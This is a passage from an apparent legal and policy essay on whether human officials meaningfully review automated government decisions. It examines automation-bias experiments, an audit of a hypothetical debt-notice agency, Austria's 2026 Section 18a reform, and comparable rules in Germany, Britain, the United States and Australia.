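Officers who rejected 400 notices at random would stop about 16 wrong ones and cancel 384 debts that people really owe, but they would have the same override rate as perfect reviewers. An auditor has to know which notices were wrong to tell the two groups apart.

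Michigan's unemployment fraud system is one of the few for which error rates exist both with and without human review. According to Crootof and colleagues, 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human reviewer took part, and 44% were still wrong when one did. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference.

### What experiments show about automation bias

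It would be easy to conclude from these cases that officials simply obey computers. Experiments give a more complicated picture.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction about the teachers and other information that cast doubt on it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the experiments, which therefore gave no evidence that people trusted machines too much.

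In the second experiment, with 904 other participants, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, a pattern known as selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, and they may also have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

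Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found another kind of selectivity in *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed a computer's recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. The sample is small, but the result casts doubt on laws that rely on explanations to make oversight work. Officers who accept only advice they already agree with are making their own decisions, but they will correct few errors that they share with the software.

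The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger experiment in 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The participants were not officials, and a single recommendation rarely reveals that a system discriminates. A caseworker would have the same difficulty, so it is unrealistic to expect one to notice a bias that appears only across hundreds of files.

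The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Besides the score, staff had information from the call and from county records.

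People seem most useful when they know something that the program does not, which fits the Amsterdam ruling. Warnings about a program's limitations are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) in which the kind of warning that Wisconsin's highest court required in *Loomis* had limited effects.

### An audit of the fictitious agency

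Suppose the agency announces that an official now reviews every overpayment notice. It assigns the reviews to five officers, who each work 35 hours a week. Their combined 175 hours leave 63 seconds for each of the 10,000 notices, even without breaks. All five have legal training and can cancel any notice.

An auditor can begin by checking the logs for how long each file was open, whether the officer looked at anything besides the draft, and how much the officers differ from one another. If the officers usually opened the wage record but rarely opened the claimant's messages, they could not have noticed the wrong month in the woman's record.

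To measure how many errors the officers catch, the auditor can secretly add 100 notices from old cases where the agency knows the debt was wrong, and stop them before they are mailed. If the officers catch ten, their true detection rate, allowing for chance, is probably between 5% and 18%. The auditor can also investigate a random sample of approved notices from scratch, by checking payslips and calling the person. This is slower, but it finds kinds of error that the auditor could not plant because nobody knew about them.

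If the officers catch a tenth of the 400 weekly errors, they stop 40 wrong notices. The other 360 go out with an official's signature, the same number as in the earlier example of review on request.

A quick check of every notice can still be a reasonable filter, and it may be worth its cost. Using the figures from the *Mathews* calculation, the 175 hours of checking cost $8,750 a week and prevent 40 errors that would have done $48,000 of harm. If the officers instead spent half an hour on each of 350 notices picked at random, they would find only about 14 errors.

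Officials have not necessarily made 10,000 decisions. Under the European guidelines, the agency would have trouble showing that the officers considered all the relevant data in 63 seconds. It would be safer to treat the notices as automated, with a law that authorises them and a real right to review. An American claimant might never see the logs, because the courts are reluctant to examine how officials reach decisions. An inspector general or auditor does not face that obstacle, so a law that requires regular tests and published results could help people who cannot prove anything themselves.

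The audit is also relevant to who gets blamed. A signed notice suggests that an officer is responsible for any mistake in it, although management chose how many notices five people should check. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* warns against this kind of "scapegoating", which harms a reviewer's reputation just as much when the blame is informal. As with pre-signed arrest warrants, the signature makes it easy to shift blame, here from the agency to its own staff.

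### Ben Green's objection and the case for defining the official's role

Green (2021), a scholar of technology policy, questions whether legislators should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility, because a person was supposedly in charge.

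The first part of this argument is somewhat too general. The hotline staff in Allegheny County did correct errors, and Michigan's reviewers may have prevented some. Even so, Green's second point holds wherever a legislature accepts a risky system because of a safeguard that nobody has tested, such as the five officers with 63 seconds. He again made the practical point that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule in the *Financial Times*, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

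Crootof and colleagues accept much of this evidence and cite Green for it, but they propose a different remedy. They criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators fall into it when they add a human who is supposed to make up for a machine's weakness and forget that the combination creates new problems. Crootof and colleagues argue that a law should first specify what the person is there to do.

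"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles a person may have in an automated decision. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, bear responsibility, stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job, or help people use the system. These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision must understand how the machine reached it but does not necessarily need the power to change it. New York's rule against displacing public employees mainly protects jobs, and an employee can fill that role just by being there.

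Suppose the fictitious agency's law reads: "An official shall review every overpayment notice before it is issued." Under Green's proposal, the legislature would amend the law to require that, before using the software, the agency justify using an algorithm for this task and present evidence that officials can perform the review. The public would then examine this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not proceed without approval. A trial like the audit above would have shown that the officers missed nine errors in ten, and the agency would have had to change or abandon the plan.

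Crootof, Kaminski and Price would rewrite the requirement itself. If the official is there to correct errors of fact, the statute should state that purpose and provide for access to the claimant's messages, authority to cancel the debt, training and a manageable workload. They point to American rail regulations, which require designers of automatic train controls to allow for an operator's limited ability to process large amounts of information. If the official is there for the sake of dignity, the statute should entitle the claimant to speak to someone who can decide whether to believe her, rather than have an official read 10,000 drafts.

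Both proposals have weaknesses. Public approval does not guarantee a sound system, since an elected government supported Robodebt for years. A carefully defined role can still be impossible to perform, and agencies have an interest in describing it to fit their existing staff. The proposals work better together, because a test before launch needs a stated purpose to measure against. For a mass process like overpayment notices, Green's demand for evidence should come first, since a well-drafted duty would not give the five officers more than their 63 seconds. For a hearing, where one official deals with one person, defining the role matters most.

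## How the requirement is waived or repealed, and what limits this

Legislatures have the most ways to waive a human requirement. They can repeal it, make exceptions to it, as the United States does for electronically calculated tax penalties, or treat a program's output as an official's decision, as Australia's computer-decision clauses do. An executive can withdraw its own directives without asking parliament, and it can widen automation by regulation where a statute allows it. The person affected can sometimes waive the requirement too, by consenting, as Article 22 of the GDPR allows, or by not objecting in time.

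In Austria's 2026 reform, parliament created an exception to the requirement, ministers or the authorities themselves choose which cases it covers, and each recipient can require an official's involvement by objecting.

### Austria's approval rule

Section 18(3) of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act requires the person authorised to approve a written decision to do so with a signature or an electronic proof of identity, as JUSLINE's *§ 18 AVG Erledigungen* shows. The government's explanatory notes to the reform, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, confirm that this person must be a human being, even where a machine produces decisions in large numbers. Without the approval, there is no legally effective decision. In Germany, by contrast, a decision that an authority automates without permission is normally unlawful but still takes effect.

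The rule had exceptions before 2026. Tax law had long allowed computer-generated decisions, and a 2023 act on the public broadcasting contribution allowed fully automated ones. Authorities that followed the general code could not issue either kind.

The lower house voted to change this on 23 September 2026. Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026) reports that the three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, voted in favour and the opposition FPÖ and Greens voted against. APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the upper house approved the act on 8 October. The act takes effect at the end of the day on which the government promulgates it.

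Section 18(3) remains the general rule, and the new Section 18a is an exception to it. Even after Section 18a enters into force, authorities cannot make fully automated decisions until a regulation names the matters in which they are permissible, unless another statute already permits them. An authority must then announce on its website which matters it automates, and it may automate only proceedings that begin after the announcement.

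### What Section 18a allows

The government considers a decision fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out, even if an official entered the data. This is broader than the usual German reading, under which automation is only partial if an official establishes the facts. According to Parlament Österreich's notes, a draft stays under Section 18(3) only if an official examines its content comprehensively and then confirms it by an act of will. The five officers with 63 seconds for each overpayment notice would struggle to do this. If a court followed the notes, the officers' agency could not rely on their approval and would need a regulation under Section 18a.

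Under the new section, as worded in the government bill (Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*), the highest authority in the field, usually a minister, may issue the regulation. Where it has not, the authority that handles the cases may issue one, and according to the government's notes this includes matters that a minister's regulation leaves out. German law does not let an authority grant itself permission by an internal guideline. An Austrian regulation is at least public and binding, but the authority that writes it may still be the one that saves staff time.

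The matter must be suitable for full automation in view of its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. A decision based on health data or other sensitive data must also meet the GDPR's stricter conditions for such data. The section does not cover decisions on legal remedies under the code.

The authority must also keep a "determining influence" over the process. The act sets four minimum requirements for this:

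- The system must be sufficiently traceable in technical terms.
- A competent authority, or one above it, must run and document a test phase before use.
- The authority must be able to intervene in the process.
- Continuing checks must ensure that the decisions are lawful and let the authority revoke wrong ones in time.

These requirements leave much to the authority, because the act doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum sample, or require the authority to publish the test results. The fictitious agency could document that 4% of its notices were wrong and still argue that it had completed the test phase, although it would have more trouble showing that its checks kept the decisions lawful. The government expects officials to check random samples, with the number depending on the subject.

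Section 18a does not exclude discretionary decisions. The government argued that discretion and vague legal terms do not in themselves rule out automation, and it cited scholars who would allow automation where the administration can settle in advance, for example by decree, how to use its discretion. The German argument about internal guidelines is similar, but in Austria this reasoning determines what a general statute permits. A ministry could set out when a garage may stand closer to the boundary than the rules normally allow, and let software apply that policy. A homeowner with an unusual plot would first get a standard answer, and an official would consider her case only if she objected.

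State Secretary Alexander Pröll, who is responsible for digitalisation, told the constitutional committee that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, would qualify, and he expressly excluded individual building permits (APA-OTS, *KI in der Verwaltung*, 2026). His statement is a useful guide to the government's plans, but the act contains no such list. The "suitable" standard also loosens as software improves, because the state of technology is part of the test.

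The notes set stricter requirements for machine learning than the act does. An official can approve a rule-based program once, since the rules fix the outcome of every case in advance. A learning system's results are harder to predict or trace, so the authority must also be able to trace the training data and must test the system to be confident that its results follow the law. The system should not normally keep changing how it reaches results. Any adjustment, such as for a new court ruling, needs fresh approval and another test phase. Cornelißen points out that the expected ban on self-learning systems appears only in the notes, and that each change in the law therefore requires a software release with its own budget and timetable.

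The government admitted in the notes that a strict reading of traceability would make learning systems practically unusable. It therefore asks for enough information to make a well-founded forecast of what the system will produce. A forecast across thousands of cases may be enough for the head of an authority, but it would not explain why the program calculated that the woman with the mistyped starting date owes money. To find that out, she would have to rely on her right to an explanation under the GDPR.

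### The label, the objection and the power to revoke

Every automated decision must carry the authority's name, the date, an electronic official seal and a statement that it is fully automated. The same reform removes the approving official's name from many ordinary decisions, because a printout with the official seal no longer needs it. The government argued that the name serves no particular procedural purpose there. The name isn't needed to prove which authority issued a decision, but it also shows the recipient whom to ask about it. Without it, the statement that a decision is fully automated may be the only visible sign of whether a person approved it.

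A recipient can object within two weeks and, as Cornelißen notes, need not give reasons. The objection cancels the decision at once, even if the decision was correct. An official must approve any new decision, and the authority may not use the code's shortened procedure, which skips the investigation of the facts.

This is a much stronger form of human review on request than American reconsideration or a Dutch objection. The woman's objection would cancel her debt, and the agency would have to look into her employment dates before demanding the money again.

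Its weakness is that it depends on her acting within two weeks. Suppose the agency sends 10,000 notices a week, 400 of them wrong. If 10% of people with a wrong notice object, and so do 5% of those who really owe the money, some only to gain time, the agency would receive 520 objections, 40 of them about mistakes. At half an hour each, they would take 260 hours, or the work of six or seven officials. The agency would need 125 officials to spend half an hour on every notice. With objections alone, however, 360 people a week would still owe money because of a wrong notice.

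An earlier draft, sent out for comment in March 2026, offered more. It would have let people refuse full automation at the start of a proceeding and get an official instead, according to Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen* to that draft. The later bill dropped this choice. The loss matters most to applicants, who know that a decision is coming, since someone who first hears of an overpayment when the notice arrives could hardly have used the choice.

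The notes to the final bill also describe a plain-language summary that would accompany each automated decision and cover the right to object. The bill itself does not require this summary, so recipients may not get one. The notice of an automated decision must still explain the remedy, as it must for other decisions.

The authority, or one above it, can revoke or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months. It must preserve acquired rights as far as possible, and an official must approve any new decision. The March draft had proposed either six months for unlawful decisions only or three months for any decision. Parliament settled on two months for any decision.

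Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that people could not rely on a decision that the authority might withdraw because it suspected a fault, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The government can fairly answer that a single fault in a program can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices. But the new power adds little for someone in the woman's position, because Austrian authorities may already change a final decision in the recipient's favour at any time, according to Parlament Österreich's notes. The two-month power matters mainly where the correction would hurt someone, for instance if the program granted too much or reclaimed too little. People then bear part of the risk of the authority's software, although only for two months.

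### When the authority breaks the rules

The consequences depend on which rule the authority broke. If no regulation or statute permits automation in the matter, or the official seal is missing, there is no decision, because the old approval requirement still applies. If the authority skips the test phase, neglects its checks or fails to announce the automation, the decision is unlawful but still takes effect, and it becomes final unless the recipient objects in time.

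A recipient who never learns that the authority failed to test its program loses the benefit of that safeguard after two weeks. The government's position is consistent, because a recipient can cancel the decision by objecting, with or without a reason. But it means that the test phase and the checks are mostly duties towards the public, which supervisory bodies will have to enforce.

Administrative penalties follow different rules. The act lets authorities fully automate two simplified fines, penal orders and anonymous orders. They send anonymous orders when they know the car but not the driver. Neither the two-week objection under Section 18a nor the two-month power to revoke applies to these fines. The recipient can still contest a penal order, which leads to ordinary proceedings. The recipient has no remedy against an anonymous order, but it lapses if nobody pays within four weeks, and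 the authority must then investigate. Section 18a does not cover ordinary penal proceedings, so a person must approve any penalty that results.

These fines could become the reform's largest use. Austrian authorities issued about 5.8 million anonymous orders in 2024, according to Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt*, the bill's cover sheet and impact assessment. The government did not estimate how much full automation would save because it could not predict which authorities would adopt it or how widely. It calculated that leaving out the printed payment slips would save between €98,600 and €116,000 a year.

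The act also permits "no-stop" procedures, in which the authority grants something without an application or an investigation. This is possible only if the law allows the proceeding to start without an application, there is a single party, and the authority can obtain every relevant fact automatically. Family allowance already works this way. Few people will mind that no official was involved when they receive money without applying, and anyone who disagrees with the amount has the same two weeks to object.

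### The dispute over Section 18a

Critics accepted much of the reform but objected to its breadth. Michael Schilchegger of the FPÖ wanted parliament to list the suitable fields in the statute and exclude complex proceedings such as trade licensing. He said he could imagine a unanimous vote if the government compromised. Zorba proposed passing half the bill and reconsidering the rest, and asked the government to distinguish automation from AI. His party colleague Agnes Prammer doubted that AI could check whether applications were plausible, especially as applicants increasingly use AI to write them.

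Zorba's distinction is useful, but "AI" is a poor criterion for it. A fixed formula can be unlawful, as in Robodebt, and a language model may handle an unusual letter better than a table of rules. The relevant difference to a court is whether the authority can predict what the program will do. The government recognised this in its notes but left it out of the act.

After the committee's vote, Zorba said nobody had been able to tell the members which AI systems authorities would use, where the systems would run or who would control them. According to Grüne (2026), one member of the governing parties answered that the authorities would build their own. The digital rights group epicenter.works had already written to the committee to demand clear limits, and pointed to the government's AI assistant "ida" as a reason for particular caution with generative AI (*Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung,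 oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen*, 2026).

Austria's bar association, ÖRAK, objected that the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority". It argued that final responsibility must lie with a human, even if no human approves the individual decision. In the upper house, Werner Gradwohl of the FPÖ also raised concerns about responsibility.

The coalition's replies were mostly about the safeguards. Muna Duzdar of the SPÖ said the reform was about automating existing data, not asking AI to work on cases independently, and pointed to the right to object. Wolfgang Gerstl of the ÖVP said no decision would simply be left to an AI. Those assurances fit the grant applications the government had in mind better than they fit the text of Section 18a, which lets a program make the whole decision and does not exclude any kind of AI. Naming an official responsible for each system could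 have met the bar association's point with little extra work, since the authority will need someone in that role anyway to approve the program and run its checks.

### Bavaria and the federal migration bill

Bavaria loosened its rules in two steps. Its 2022 digital act omitted the condition in Section 35a that excludes discretion. The Fifth Modernisation Act, which the state parliament passed in early December 2026, lets AI make discretionary decisions.

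After 2022, a lawyer could still argue that discretion by its nature requires an act of human will, as the Bundestag's finance committee had said when it wrote Section 35a. The second step, a state statute that gives discretionary decisions to AI, rejects that view for the authorities it covers. If a program refuses the homeowner an exemption, the homeowner can no longer win merely by pointing to the word "may" in the building rules.

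The change applies to more than Bavaria's own laws, because German states generally follow their own procedural codes when they carry out federal law. It does not apply to tax offices and social benefit agencies, which have federal codes, so the fictitious agency would not benefit from it.

An authority that is allowed to automate a decision must also still follow the law on discretion. Bavarian courts can review whether it considered the relevant facts, pursued the purpose of the statute and treated like cases alike. Suppose a model refuses the exemption because the authority refused most similar requests in the past, and gives no weight to the owner's disability. The refusal is unlawful even though the authority was allowed to use the model. The flaw will be hard to prove if the refusal contains a fluent paragraph about the disability, since a model can generate reasons that did not affect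 its result.

Whether an official would still decide under a federal bill on AI in migration administration depends on what the bill permits. A clause that lets the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees analyse files or draft texts with AI leaves the decision with an official, because Section 35a requires a separate permission for full automation. To fully automate discretionary decisions, the bill would also have to override Section 35a's second condition. A general power to "use AI" should not be enough to permit full automation or to override that condition, because decisions on residence permits and deportation can seriously affect a person's fundamental rights.

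### Permits that nobody grants

A legislature can also let a decision take effect without a person or a program making it. Under Section 42a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority's silence can count as approval once a deadline passes, if a specific provision provides for this. A November 2026 plan would deem permits granted after three months.

Section 42a already sets a standard period of three months. The Bundestag published a new wording of its second paragraph in 2026, which keeps that period unless another provision sets a different one. The period starts when the authority receives the complete documents. The authority can extend it once, by a reasonable time, if the difficulty of the matter justifies it, and must give its reasons in good time. Under the new wording, applicants can demand a certificate that their documents are complete. This helps them in practice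 because an authority could otherwise let the period pass and then claim that it had never begun.

If the homeowner submits a complete application for her garage on 1 March and hears nothing, she would have her permit at the start of June. Her neighbour, unlike her, has reason to complain that no official made the decision, because nobody has weighed his interests. He can challenge a deemed permit in the same way as an ordinary one, and the authority can withdraw it under the ordinary rules if it is unlawful, but the garage may be partly built by then. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not help him, because a permit that arises from silence does not come from automated processing.

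Deemed approval works best where the risk of a wrong permit is small and falls on the applicant. It is poorly suited to overpayment notices, and legislatures are unlikely to make people owe money because an agency failed to answer them in time.

### Britain, Colorado and the White House memoranda

The United Kingdom changed its data protection law instead of its administrative law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and generally permits significant automated decisions if the controller informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data. For most public decisions, the required human involvement therefore now comes after the decision instead of before it.

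The act also lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. This power could be useful if the minister required reviewers to have access to the file and enough time to read it. But a minister could also use it to declare a cursory review sufficient, which would remove many decisions from the safeguards without a new vote on the statute.

Colorado's AI act of 2024 would have let people appeal adverse decisions in which a high-risk AI system played a substantial part, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the act in 2025 and cut it back in 2026. This took only an ordinary majority because the right to appeal came from a statute.

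An executive directive is even easier to remove. In March 2024, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, requiring federal agencies to provide human oversight of AI that affects people's rights. Where practicable, agencies also had to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human, and offer human consideration to people the AI had harmed. The next administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI but drops the general opt-out. Senior officials can waive the new memorandum's minimum practices for a particular use.

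Individuals cannot enforce either memorandum, so the change removed no enforceable right, but it did alter what agencies have to build. An agency that no longer expects people to opt out has less reason to keep trained staff who can decide cases without the software.

### Limits that Austrian courts have tested

According to Parlament Österreich's notes, Austria's Constitutional Court held in 1980 that a computer decision expresses the will of the authority if the competent official approves the printout. It also does so if the authority approves the program, provided that the program leaves the staff who operate the computer no choices of their own.

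In 1987 the court went further and held that the constitution does not require a signature or an identifiable official, or even that a decision result from a particular person's mental process. The majority in *Pintarich* took almost the opposite view of what a decision is, though it was interpreting a statute that gave the power to an office-holder.

The 1987 ruling also set two limits that no ordinary Austrian statute can remove. The recipient must be able to see which authority is responsible, and that authority must actually have caused the decision and be able to exercise a determining influence on the process. Section 18a takes its phrase from the second limit. If a contractor's system sent out debt notices in the fictitious agency's name without the agency having caused them, the notices would violate the constitution whatever the statute said. Using a contractor is not in itself forbidden,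 and in 2006 the Administrative Court accepted fully automated tax decisions even where a service provider entered the data and controlled the program on the authority's behalf.

All of these rulings concerned programs that follow fixed rules. The court in 1980 could insist that nobody at the keyboard had a choice because those rules determined the result. An authority that uses a learning model approves the system without knowing each result in advance. The government argues that tests, traceable training data and continuing checks give the authority enough influence. It relied on scholars, including Denk, Mayrhofer and Parycek, for parts of this argument, and no ruling on Section 18a has yet tested the argument.

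The same uncertainty affects Article 20 of the constitution, under which officials generally have to follow their superiors' instructions. Ministers can answer to parliament for their departments because their instructions reach the people who decide. Software can be part of this chain if it carries out instructions reliably, and it may follow them more closely than a distracted clerk. But a minister who wants a learning system to treat a group of cases differently must either wait for a new approval and another test phase or take those cases out of automation. This is a stronger argument for a working way to stop the system than for a human in every case.

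Markus Tschank of the FPÖ called the bill constitutionally questionable and said it gave authorities a blanket power without clear limits. Selma Yildirim of the SPÖ saw no conflict with the constitution. The blanket power may be Tschank's stronger objection, because Austria's constitution requires a statute to determine the essential content of the regulations made under it, and "suitable" is a broad word for a choice that may cover anything from dog licences to disability support. The government can reply that the section also lists safeguards and that a court can review each regulation.

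### Limits that German scholars infer from the Basic Law

Three principles of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, could limit Bavaria's power to waive or repeal the requirement. The Federal Constitutional Court has applied them only in disputes about people and organisations, so their effect on automated administrative decisions is mostly a matter of scholarly argument.

Under Article 33(4), the state must as a rule entrust the exercise of sovereign powers, as a permanent function, to members of the public service who have a special duty of loyalty. The article was written to keep such powers from unreliable people and private interests, but read literally it also excludes machines, which have no duty of loyalty. In 2012 the court allowed Hesse to let privately organised hospitals detain mentally ill offenders, because "as a rule" permits justified exceptions. Supporters of automation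 can add that an authority which runs its own software has not handed its powers to anyone else. Their argument is good for a few bound decisions but weakens as a state automates more fields, because at some point automation is no longer an exception.

The principle of democracy requires an unbroken chain of legitimation from the voters through parliament and the government to whoever exercises public power. In 1995 the court used it to strike down rules in Schleswig-Holstein that gave public employees' representatives too much say in official decisions. Applied to software, the principle would require somebody accountable to parliament to determine what the program does. A fixed set of rules that a ministry has approved easily meets this requirement, perhaps better than the habits of a local office do. The requirement is harder to meet with a model that weighs interests in ways its owner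 cannot predict, and Bavaria's act allows such models.

Article 1 protects human dignity, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. Some scholars infer that a machine should not decide serious matters about a person. This argument is persuasive for a decision to remove a child from its parents, but not for a €33.73 broadcasting fee notice, since few people would feel more respected if a clerk had calculated the amount. No constitutional amendment can remove the dignity guarantee, so it would be the strongest of the three limits if the court accepted the scholars' argument. That is a reason to expect the court to confine the argument to grave cases.

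The closest ruling came in 2023 and was based on another ground, the right to control one's personal data. The court found the rules in Hesse and Hamburg on automated police data analysis unconstitutional, and said that police could use learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. It did not require a human to make every resulting decision. Someone challenging the Bavarian act could build on this ruling by questioning whether the person affected, and later a court, can find out how the system reached its result.

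### What EU law still requires

The GDPR binds all of these legislatures except the British and American ones. Under the SCHUFA judgment, any law that authorises automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention, and the Austrian and Bavarian legislatures cannot repeal that requirement. Austria's objection procedure probably satisfies it, since an official of the same authority must decide the case afresh. Automated decisions about individuals under Bavaria's act will breach the regulation unless the act is read together with a comparable right.

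The Austrian government stated in its impact assessment, Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt*, that the bill fell outside the scope of EU law and, on the same page, that it met the requirements of Article 22. The second statement is the one to rely on. The government also postponed assessing the data protection risks until somebody decides which matters to automate, because the risks depend on the data. That is reasonable, but it means that parliament voted before anyone had assessed the risks of any specific use.

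The automated fines are the most likely to conflict with EU law, which requires access to human intervention whether the GDPR or the directive on criminal justice data governs a particular fine. A driver who contests a penal order gets ordinary proceedings and a human decision, which should meet this requirement. The recipient of an anonymous order has no formal way to ask for a person and can only leave the fine unpaid for four weeks, which forces the authority to investigate. A court would have to decide whether forcing an investigation by not paying counts as access to human intervention.

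## Which steps of enforcement still need an official who can refuse

Most rules that require a human decision cover only the decision itself. If the woman with the mistyped starting date ignores her notice, the agency can withhold part of a later benefit, or collect from her wages or bank account. Some debtors also lose a driving licence, and an officer may eventually come to seize property or make an arrest. Each of these steps has its own statute, so the eighth check must be repeated for each one.

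For each step in each country, the table cites one provision that shows whether the law requires a person. The provisions concern different kinds of debt and duty because hardly any debt goes through all five steps.

| Step | Germany | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No. An automated notice may omit the official's name and signature (Section 37(5), Administrative Procedure Act) | No. A program may decide for the Secretary (Section 6A, Social Security (Administration) Act) | No. The debtor must get written notice, but no particular official has to sign it (31 U.S.C. 3716(a)) |
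| Set-off against payments | Usually. The agency "may" set off a debt, so it has discretion (Section 51, Social Code Book I) | No. The Secretary sets the deductions, and Section 6A lets a program do so (Section 1231, Social Security Act) | In name. A Treasury disbursing official "shall" make the deduction (31 U.S.C. 3716(c)) |
| Seizure of wages or accounts | Usually. The enforcement authority has discretion (Section 309, Tax Code) | Yes, for fines in New South Wales (Section 73, Fines Act) | Only on request. The debtor can ask for a hearing first (31 U.S.C. 3720D) |
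| Licence suspension | Yes, unless a law permits automation. The authority must withdraw the licence at eight penalty points (Section 4, Road Traffic Act) | No. The New South Wales transport agency suspends a fine defaulter's licence (Section 66, Fines Act) | No. States must have power to suspend licences over unpaid child support (42 U.S.C. 666(a)(16)) |
| Physical force | Yes. Enforcement officers seize goods (Section 285, Tax Code) | Yes. An officer detains people who have no visa (Section 189, Migration Act) | Yes. Only a marshal or other authorised officer may carry out an arrest warrant (Rule 4, Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure) |

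All three countries firmly require a person only where the state uses force. Set-off and seizure are easier to automate because the state, an employer or a bank already holds the money, and an electronic message is enough to move it.

Germany keeps an official involved in enforcement the longest, mostly as a side effect of its rules on discretion. According to the Bundestag's finance committee, an official must handle benefit decisions that involve discretion, and the Tax Code's general permission for automated decisions covers assessments but not seizures. A German agency could therefore let a program send the woman's notice, but an official should decide whether to deduct the money from her next payment.

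In Australia, Section 6A applies to any decision the Secretary may make under social security law. Under this section, a debt can go from notice to deduction without anyone looking at it. Even a garnishee notice, which orders a bank or employer to hand over the debtor's money, can be issued this way. In the United States, an agency can take up to 15% of a debtor's disposable pay without going to court, and the debtor gets a hearing beforehand only by asking in time.

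### Present, but unable to refuse

Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines in New South Wales, shows why having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Since 1998 it has had the power to take fines directly from people's bank accounts through garnishee orders. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW*, staff at first issued each order by hand, and from 2016 a new system helped to issue them in high volumes. FST Media reports that the number issued each year rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. Account holders had received reminders about the debt but no warning of the order.

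The Ombudsman found that the system breached the Fines Act from January 2016 to March 2019. The Act lets Revenue NSW issue an order only if an authorised person is satisfied that the conditions are met, and no authorised person had gone through the reasoning this requires. Mr Pintarich lost because of the same idea of a decision, which here counted against the agency. According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*, Revenue NSW had seen no need for legal advice because it thought its later changes had dealt with any concerns.

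One of those changes came in March 2019, when Revenue NSW added a manual step for a member of staff after the Ombudsman raised the issue, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government*. The Ombudsman still criticised the process for the three years that followed. IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards* reports that staff lacked a clear and complete basis for their decisions, and that the system did not fully record how they reached them. At the 2018–19 volume, staff would have had to deal with some 6,400 orders every working day. They were present, as the law required, but they could hardly have refused an order for a good reason, because they might not have seen that reason. The NSW Government has promised to carry out all the Ombudsman's recommendations.

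Other officials judge the facts but have no discretion over what to do about them. Section 189 of Australia's Migration Act requires an officer to detain anyone the officer knows or reasonably suspects is in the country without a visa. The officer can doubt the facts, but cannot release a sick or elderly person on the grounds that detention would be pointless. The American disbursing official who "shall" deduct a debt from a payment has even less discretion, because another agency has already certified that the debt exists.

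### The German duty to object

German civil servants have a duty to speak up about unlawful orders, which lawyers call *Remonstration*. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act, which the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) publishes online, imposes it on federal officials. Section 36 of the Civil Servant Status Act, reproduced by the Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt, does the same for officials of the states and municipalities. Both start from the principle that officials bear full personal responsibility for the legality of what they do. The procedure has three steps:

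1. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell the immediate superior without delay.
2. If the superior upholds the order and the doubts remain, the official must go to the next superior up.
3. If that superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but no longer bears responsibility for it. The official can demand the confirmation in writing.

The official must still refuse if the order violates human dignity, or if carrying it out would be a crime or a regulatory offence and the official can recognise this. In an emergency, when there is no time to reach the higher superior, the immediate superior can insist that the official comply at once.

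A leaflet from the Bezirksregierung Münster, a regional authority, tells teachers to carry out the order as soon as the head of the school upholds it, and to approach the next level afterwards if they still have doubts. Read literally, Section 36 requires compliance only once the higher superior has confirmed the order, so a teacher who follows the leaflet gives up the delay that the second step provides.

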